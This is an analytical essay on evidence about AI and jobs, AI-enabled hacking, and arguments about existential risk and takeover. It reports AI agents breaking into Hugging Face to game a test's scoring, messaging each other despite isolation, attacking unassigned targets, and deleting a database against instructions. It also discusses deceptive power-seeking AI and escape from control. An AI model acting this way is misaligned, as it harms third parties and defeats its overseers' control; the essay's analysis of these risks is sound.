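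Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Higher interest rates also discouraged hiring after 2022, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when technology companies are excluded. However, some of the gap predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms. Adjusting for education also shrinks the gap, but this is hard to interpret, because if AI mainly affects work that requires a degree, the adjustment removes some of AI's effect too.

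Even if AI caused the whole gap, this wouldn't show that it can do a junior employee's job. Some employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year.

### Studies that find less

The Budget Lab at Yale has repeatedly looked for an effect of AI on the whole labour market. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the Yale researchers say their first report, from 2025, tracked the percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI, and found that these had hardly changed. They also found no sign that a growing share of the unemployed came from exposed jobs.

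The Yale result is compatible with a large effect on a small group. If young people in exposed jobs would normally make up 3 percent of all workers, and there were 19 percent fewer of them, the exposed share of the workforce would fall by roughly half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss among other changes in employment. The result is good evidence against a general collapse in office work, but much weaker evidence that AI has harmed nobody.

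A newer study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), does find that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations aren't losing their jobs faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones. Like the ADP records, this points to weaker hiring.

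Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such increase among new graduates as a group. They examined a national survey for June, July and August 2026, when many graduates were looking for their first job. Unemployment was no higher than in earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. However, a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop, and would then count as employed.

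In Europe, the weakness in hiring also affects experienced workers. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group compared vacancies registered with the French public employment service. Within the same sector, vacancies have grown 12.4 percent less since ChatGPT's release for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). The figures for Germany and Sweden are 10.8 and 10.2 percent. In France, the shortfall is about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one.

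This is compatible with the ADP study, in which experienced workers did well, because vacancies and employment measure different things. A company can keep its experienced accountants while no longer advertising for more. Aurélien Duthoit, an economist at Coface, says the first adjustments can happen quietly, when a company postpones hiring or doesn't replace someone who leaves. If so, experienced workers may be secure in their current jobs but have trouble finding new ones. The researchers do not claim to have isolated AI's effect, although they found no significant relationship between exposure to AI and vacancies before ChatGPT.

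Employers give a more positive account. In an OECD survey reported in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), firms that used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. Eleven percent had cut staff over the previous year, and few of those named AI as a major reason. Growing companies are more likely both to hire people and to buy new software, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

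### Freelancers

Freelancers should feel the effects of AI early, because clients can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and New York University followed 92,547 freelance writers on Upwork. According to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*, the number of writing jobs fell by 2 percent and monthly earnings by 5.2 percent in the first few months after ChatGPT's release, and the most experienced writers lost the most.

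These losses were small, but they came from a very limited product. Almost three years later, the best AI system could complete only 2.5 percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, though that test includes little ordinary writing. The best score has since reached 41.3 percent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Writers began to lose income long before AI was a plausible substitute for freelancers in general.

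AI may also weaken a skilled freelancer's position by improving the work of cheaper competitors. A study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that clients now treat skilled and less skilled workers as more interchangeable. A skilled freelancer could then lose work to another person who uses AI.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study released with Upwork on 10 November 2026, emphasises the opportunities, reporting larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for AI-related projects than for others in the same kind of work and month. On AI-related hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, but clients advertised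 hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher. The two kinds of contract come from different samples, but the budgets are most likely bigger because the projects are bigger, not because they pay better per hour.

The price and hours figures run only to April 2026 and compare only projects that clients posted, so they leave out a client who used to hire a copywriter and now posts nothing. OpenAI and Upwork also have a commercial interest in showing that AI brings work to freelancers, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

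### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Newspapers often measure AI's effect on jobs by a monthly count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The count covers job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports that they attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 percent, to AI, along with 142,393 of the cuts announced since January, or about 21 percent. The number attributed to AI since January was 160 percent higher than in the same period of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

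The monthly figures are a reason for caution:

| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | about 1,270 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The sixteenfold jump in the count between October and November reflects plans announced by a few large companies, not a matching improvement in AI's ability to replace workers. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and the insurer Allstate also announced sizeable cuts. Consumer products companies and insurers together announced 22,518 cuts that month, so these two firms probably account for much of the jump. In Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the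 count, said that both had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" the cuts to AI.

The Challenger count puts all of Procter & Gamble's planned job cuts in one month, although they are spread over several years and some may never happen. Some of the automation in a company's factories and warehouses may also have little to do with recent AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it is losing customers or hired too many people, so managers have a reason to exaggerate AI's part. The count records the managers' explanations, which nobody checks.

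Other employers may understate AI's role to avoid bad publicity, and the count leaves out jobs that companies decide not to fill. Since most of the other evidence points to reduced hiring, the count could exaggerate AI's effect on layoffs and still miss most of the harm.

Whatever their cause, the announced cuts are small compared with the whole labour market. In the last week of November, 181,000 Americans filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits, the lowest weekly figure since 1969 but still more than the cuts employers had attributed to AI in eleven months. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employment fell by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000, but that unemployment was only 4 percent. Challenger says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)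 that manufacturers and insurers have now joined technology companies in citing AI.

### One success is enough for an attacker

An employee has to do many different things well, day after day, while someone breaking into a computer network needs only one way in. An attacker usually loses little by failing and can still try the next company.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of five. A model with this success rate would be too unreliable for an employer, but it could still be useful to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

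The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's chances. A model that can't get past a particular defence may fail every time, however often it tries. The simulated network also had nobody defending it, whereas a real company may notice an intruder before they do any damage. An intrusion normally takes several steps, and the defenders may only have to detect one of them. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. The asymmetry still means that a model can be dangerous long before it is reliable, but it doesn't prove that AI will make networks less secure overall.

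Jones uses a similar asymmetry to argue that weak links slow AI's benefits but may even speed up its risks. In his example, a criminal could use an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering, but not at everything else, to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI would have to handle loans, complaints, fraud and regulators to run a bank, but it might only have to disable the payment system to bring the bank to a halt.

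AI can cause harm even without a criminal directing it. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. An earlier and less capable OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The targets weren't real, and the version OpenAI sells to the public refuses advanced requests of this kind.

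Two months earlier, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and METR thought their main aim was to work out how the test was scored.

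A firm could not have used these agents as employees, because they broke into another company to get a better score. Such unreliability is one of the sceptics' main reasons for thinking that AI won't replace workers, and here it also caused the harm. It caused harm on a smaller scale when the coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions.

### Other reasons for doubt

These harms are possible under all four meanings of "cannot". Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine can match human intelligence in general, a machine can answer telephones or break into a network. Even if known methods are too unreliable to replace workers, employers may use them badly. Partial replacement could save money in most industries even if full replacement were unprofitable in all of them. A law that reserves decisions for people may restrain courts and employers, but it won't restrain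 criminals.

Doubting that AI can fully replace people is therefore no reason to dismiss job losses or damage to security, though there may be other reasons. Someone who doubts the job losses can point to low unemployment and no clear effect on the workforce as a whole. That case would be stronger if hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI recovered while AI kept improving, and weaker if the decline in vacancies for experienced workers turned into a decline in their employment. Someone who doubts the damage to security would have to show that defenders are fixing weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, and we can't determine this from the institute's simulations or the breach at Hugging Face.

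## If full substitution fails, does the case for existential risk fail too?

Whether an existential catastrophe would require far more capable AI than a round of layoffs or a break-in at a company depends on how the catastrophe would come about. People might slowly lose their influence because nobody needed them any more, AI systems might take power against people's wishes, or a person might use AI to kill on an enormous scale. These routes require very different things of AI, so an argument can rule out one without ruling out the others.

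### When nobody needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system has to plot against anyone. In condensed form, their premises are:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
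2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of these roles.
3. Systems that no longer need people drift away from what people want.
4. People can't stop the drift, because losing influence in one system weakens them in the others.
5. The loss is permanent, and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

Governments, for example, have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to run schools and share power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after those communities were gone.

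In the milder version of the scenario, people stay comfortable while their share of the economy shrinks, much as in Restrepo's model, where wages hold up but labour's share of income tends to zero. In the severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the severe version as a flowchart in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work, which leaves people unable to meet their basic needs. A government could prevent this by paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues would question why it would keep paying people it no longer needed.

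The arguments against full substitution count directly against the second premise. If people kept even 3 percent of tasks, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the economy would still depend on human workers, and a strike would stop it. Laws that reserve some decisions for people would also preserve some human influence, for as long as the laws lasted.

Most people could lose their influence long before AI replaced everyone. Only the workers who did the remaining tasks would have the power to stop the economy. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, probably because too many people compete for too few human tasks. Some oil-rich states already need little from most of their citizens, even though no machine has replaced them. Such a state may be oppressive, but its rulers are human and can be overthrown.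 So partial substitution could cause a severe loss of influence, but it gives weaker support than full substitution would to the claim that the loss would be permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the fourth premise instead. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, as if nobody would organise to oppose a slide towards disaster. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to make them powerless may strike or vote for restrictions while they still can.

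This is a good objection to the idea that the process would go smoothly. California's new limits on automated dismissal show that opposition can succeed, although legislators had to narrow them considerably. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated resistance, and argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They add that expectations can speed up the decline, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire. Jedlička himself thinks the conflict that people's expectations provoke could be among the worst disruptions.

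### AI that seeks power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the best-known argument that AI systems might take control. He gave each premise a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI with advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
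| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

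Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. He calls the figures subjective and unstable, so they are more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk.

The first premise is the one about AI's abilities, and it requires much less than full substitution. "Advanced skills" means outperforming the best people at some set of tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy. "Planning" means choosing actions by using a model of the world to predict their results. "Strategic awareness" means that this model covers, for example, what would happen if the system gained more computing power or if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because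 its model of the world covers only the board.

Carlsmith expects such systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. A system told to cure a disease could do more with extra computers, and nothing if someone turned it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't require machines to have consciousness or a will, so Landgrebe and Smith's claim that they can have neither does not answer it. A chess program, for example, makes moves that help it win without wanting to win in any human sense.

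A machine could have these abilities and still be unable to wire a house or look after a toddler. Carlsmith says that the risk does not require human-level AI. But he admits that he set the bar low and that some systems above it might not be very threatening. In a footnote he says that if he had to choose a more precise threshold, he would choose AI that does roughly any task better and more cheaply than people. A sceptic about substitution can therefore reasonably lower the first probability. Halving it would halve the total, from about 5 percent to 2.6 percent. To bring the total close to zero, the sceptic would have to show that no AI will combine planning and strategic awareness with even a few of the dangerous skills.

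Unreliability is a stronger objection here than it was for ordinary hacking, because people may shut down or retrain an AI system they catch seeking power. If each step of a 100-step secret plan had a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would have only a 37 percent chance. People would also learn of the danger from early, clumsy attempts.

Carlsmith expects such warnings but doubts they would be enough. Developers who punish an AI system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies they can detect. More capable systems would make fewer visible mistakes, so the warnings could stop without anyone fixing the cause. Some companies would continue anyway, because the systems were profitable or a rival was using them. He compares the problem to climate change, which scientists understood decades before governments did much about it.

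The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a limited warning of this kind, since it did far less damage than Carlsmith's fourth premise describes. OpenAI later paused some of its training, a stronger reaction than a pessimist might have expected. It is harder to tell whether the changes that followed dealt with the cause.

### A person with a weapon

Of the routes to existential catastrophe, misuse requires the least of AI. Someone has to want to kill a very large number of people, AI has to give them an ability they lacked, such as designing a dangerous virus, and there has to be nothing else that stops them. AI doesn't need aims of its own, and it could be useless at every other kind of work, so arguments about whether it can do a whole job are nearly irrelevant to this risk.

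The argument from tacit knowledge is the exception, because it also applies to biological weapons. Growing and spreading a pathogen takes laboratory skills that are hard to convey in writing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody died. AI might be able to coach a beginner through the steps that went wrong, but it would have to supply know-how that people seldom write down.

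The gap between catastrophe and existential catastrophe is also especially large for misuse. An attack that killed hundreds of millions of people would be worse than any war in history, but the survivors could probably rebuild. To argue that misuse could cause an existential catastrophe, one must also show that the weapon would reach nearly everyone or that civilisation would never recover. Narrow AI makes a terrible attack more plausible but does little to show either.

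### Would AI destroy the people who keep it running?

Sceptics also reply that even a very intelligent and hostile machine would need the electricity and chips that people supply. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would also doom itself, because the power grid would fail. Even with power, its chips would last only about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, in which engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship. A careful AI would practise every step beforehand, but people could detect a machine making chips much more easily than one lying about its aims.

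The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient" for AI that could keep running and making copies of itself if every human died. Self-sufficiency requires less than full substitution. The machines would have to mine quartz, mend power lines and build robots, but not run kindergartens or sentence criminals. Laws that reserve decisions for people and customers who prefer human service would therefore do little to delay self-sufficiency. The obstacles would be dexterity, tacit knowledge and the number of different physical tasks.

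In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long these obstacles will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

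Lee's evidence is mostly about how slowly machines spread through the physical world. He visited a company that makes delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. A humanoid robot would also have to work for years without constant repairs. Even where robots did 99 percent of a task, someone would have to be there to do the rest, at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

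Cotra replies that chip factories can't keep up with demand, so companies have a strong incentive to train AI on their workers' know-how. She expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, and thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. The experiments at Apple support her view of robots, since the same robot system performed much better with a better general-purpose model. She also thinks very intelligent AI might skip robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Nobody has built such machines, so this possibility is weak evidence for a ten-year forecast. The record so far supports Lee more than Cotra, although it comes mostly from robots with much weaker software than today's.

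Even if Lee is right, the need for human workers protects people less than it appears to. An AI system in control could keep the people it needed and force them to work, and permanent servitude would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Slavery persisted even though slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. Lee accepts that AI could in theory direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything those people do, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI might take over and keep control while it still relied on people for physical work.

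The risk depends partly on how many people AI still needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of workers, and it would be very hard to coerce or deceive all of them. If automation reduced the number to a few thousand, prisoners or willing helpers would be enough. Cotra thinks someone should work out the number and track it, which would be more informative than arguing about whether AI needs people at all.

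AI could also take control first and become self-sufficient later. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, writes in Scientific American that his team concluded an AI system could wipe out humanity only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded people to help and to hide what it was doing, and could carry on without human support. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that a system that had secured control could take as long as it liked to acquire whatever it lacked. That answers the objection about timing, but it assumes that people would never regain control while the machines still needed them.

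Finally, dependence deters only an AI system that cares about its own future and judges it correctly. AI Impacts concedes that its argument does not apply to a system without long-term goals, but notes that such a system would also have less reason to seize power. An AI system's need for electricity would not deter a person from using it to start a pandemic. The self-sufficiency argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will deliberately exterminate people in the next few years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that people could permanently lose control of AI, and it does not address misuse.

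### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for taking AI seriously while rejecting existential risk as a guide to policy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both changed the world.

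Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's full economic effects to take decades, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products built with them, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast organisations and laws can change. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to discover its faults and correct them.

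Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A system can be very good at a task without having permission to do much, as a brilliant accountant may not be allowed to sign cheques. Engineers already know many ways to limit a system's power, including audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving a program access only to what it needs. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of control. They doubt that AI will far surpass people at the skills needed for a takeover, and predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI had matched professional forecasters by the summer of 2026, so the forecasting prediction holds so far, but only narrowly.

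Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues harmful aims of its own, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and that research might settle the question. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. They reply that a machine that took instructions so literally would fail at simple tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They prefer to counter misuse with defences outside the model, such as better email filters, faster software repairs and preparation for pandemics. They call this approach resilience, because it helps whether or not their view of AI is right. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organisations, since that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

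Carlsmith had already replied to the paperclip argument. He agrees that nobody will deliberately use an obviously disobedient machine, but he worries about one that understands what its testers want and behaves well until it has more power. He compares it to a species of chimpanzee cleverer than people, which designs vaccines in exchange for food. The better the vaccines, the harder it would be to keep the chimpanzees locked up, although their good behaviour in the laboratory would reveal little about what they would do outside it. Success at small tasks is strong evidence that a machine is competent, but weaker evidence about how it will behave when its opportunities change.

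Control may also be less stable than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because a firm deciding whether to drop a human check counts only what errors would cost the firm itself. In the earlier example, where an undetected error cost the firm $5,000, it saved money by dropping a $30 check once accuracy passed 99.4 percent. If the same error cost society $1 million, the check should have stayed until accuracy reached 99.997 percent. Liability laws can close this gap for ordinary accidents by making the firm pay for the damage, but not for a disaster that costs more than everything the firm has.

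The sharpest disagreement is about whether AI could speed up its own development. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which automated AI research quickly produces machines that nobody can control. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not prevent this, because the crucial work would happen inside the AI companies, which adopt their own tools immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor think such research would face other limits, including the need to learn from use in the real world.

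In November 2025 these three and the two Princeton researchers published a list of points they agreed on. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it reaches what they call strong AGI, which would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human aims, that today's systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, and that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company would be dangerous. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether extremely capable AI is coming soon than about what it would mean. For Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt about AI's near-term abilities supports doubt about existential risk, but only together with their claims about control and resilience.

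### Why job loss is easier to believe

Many people who expect AI to eliminate jobs or help hackers regard talk of extinction as science fiction, partly because predicting the smaller harms requires accepting fewer claims. A prediction that depends on three premises, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has a probability of about 51 percent. With six such premises, the probability is 26 percent. Job losses and security breaches also don't require AI to have aims of its own, which is the most disputed part of the argument about takeover. These are sound reasons to be more confident about the smaller harms, but weaker reasons to dismiss existential catastrophe altogether, because it could come about in several ways. Misuse and gradual disempowerment don't require AI to have its own aims either.

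Another sound reason is the difference in evidence. Economists can count vacancies and payrolls, and a company knows when someone has broken into its network, but nobody can measure the frequency of human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. But the lack of past cases is not evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to record one. Researchers can still test individual premises, for example by checking whether models deceive their testers or how many workers a chip factory needs.

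Precedent provides evidence for a forecast, but it also makes the forecast feel familiar. Machines have displaced workers for centuries, which is evidence that they will do it again. An unprecedented event deserves more initial doubt, but other kinds of evidence can reduce that doubt. In 1944 no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, yet physicists who expected one to do so soon had good reasons that did not depend on precedent. People who accept the risk of mass unemployment because they have seen unemployment, but dismiss AI takeover as absurd because they have seen it only in films, are relying on familiarity.

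People can recover from a recession or a stolen database, which makes these harms less bad but not more likely. Arguments about risk often confuse the two. Recoverability also affects how long a society can wait for proof before acting. A government that underestimates job losses can raise benefits later, but one that underestimates a permanent catastrophe can't correct its mistake. That is a reason to spend something on prevention even when the probability of catastrophe is low, though it doesn't establish what the probability is.

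### Four combinations

Beliefs about full substitution and existential risk can go together in four ways. Hardly anyone states both beliefs in exactly these terms, so the people named are the closest matches:

| Will AI fully replace people? | Is existential risk serious? | Closest holder | Extra premise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that don't need people stop serving them, and nobody can reverse this |
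| Yes | No | Yann LeCun | Machines that equal or surpass people will still do as people wish |
| No, or not for decades | Yes | Charles Jones | A few dangerous skills are enough to cause permanent harm |
| No, or not for decades | No | Narayanan and Kapoor | People can contain the harm that limited AI does |

LeCun fits only partly. He expects machines eventually to surpass people in every field, though not with today's language models, and he thinks designers can make them obedient. But he imagines people directing these machines as managers direct a clever staff, so he accepts more readily that AI will be able to replace people than that it will. Restrepo's model describes full substitution without disaster, but it assumes that people keep their property and legal rights, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

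Jones expects weak links to slow AI's economic effects for decades, yet he has also argued that governments should spend far more on reducing existential risk. These views are consistent because an attacker may only have to break one link. Carlsmith's argument and the case for misuse are also compatible with slow economic effects, although neither requires denying that full substitution will come one day. A scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Jedlička also criticises, is compatible with them too. In it, manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses, with no single powerful machine behind them.

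Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Landgrebe and Smith reject both beliefs, but for a different reason. They hold that a machine would need general intelligence to take control and can never have it. If they are right, this refutes the argument about takeover but not the one about misuse, because they accept that AI can excel at specific tasks, and some of those tasks are dangerous.

### What people say when asked

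Surveys are a poor guide to how many people hold each combination, because the answers depend heavily on the question. Ananya Karanam and her colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They answered in their own words, and Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use and 7.1 percent mentioned jobs.

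This shows that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't show that 97 percent of them reject it. Only 1.2 percent mentioned security, and that doesn't mean the rest think AI poses no security risk. Karanam also counted some closely related answers separately, including alignment and control (4 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent). Direct questions produce very different results. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), roughly 40 percent of respondents to an earlier AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers gave more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. "P(doom)" means someone's estimate of the probability of disaster, but Axios points out that some people use it to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation.

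Among the public, more people accept the risk than reject it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31 percent of that sample disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons they gave:

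| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |

The statement compared AI with nuclear war, which encouraged the most common answer. Someone can think that nuclear war is the greater danger and still want governments to act on AI. Only 23.4 percent of the 31 percent, or about 7 percent of everyone asked, said outright that AI would not cause extinction, and some of them accepted other dangers. One was more worried about governments using AI against their own people. Another wrote that "AI will always rely on humans", which is the self-sufficiency argument. Very few based their answer on what AI cannot do, so doubts about its abilities seem to explain little of the public's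 disagreement. However, the answers date from 2023, and several respondents judged the danger by the weak systems they knew, with one pointing out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably.

Field asked AI experts about capability and risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Very few were safety researchers, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Field found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that might resist.

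Experts who knew less about the theory of AI safety tended to worry less. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. When Field had the experts read short passages about the dangers of AI, their views hardly changed.

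His figures do show that many experts separate the two questions. Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which he defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least about half of the experts thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing methods can produce AGI. Some of them may expect new methods to succeed, and a catastrophe need not be existential. But 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth of the experts thought both that researchers should be concerned about the risks and that the risks are overstated.
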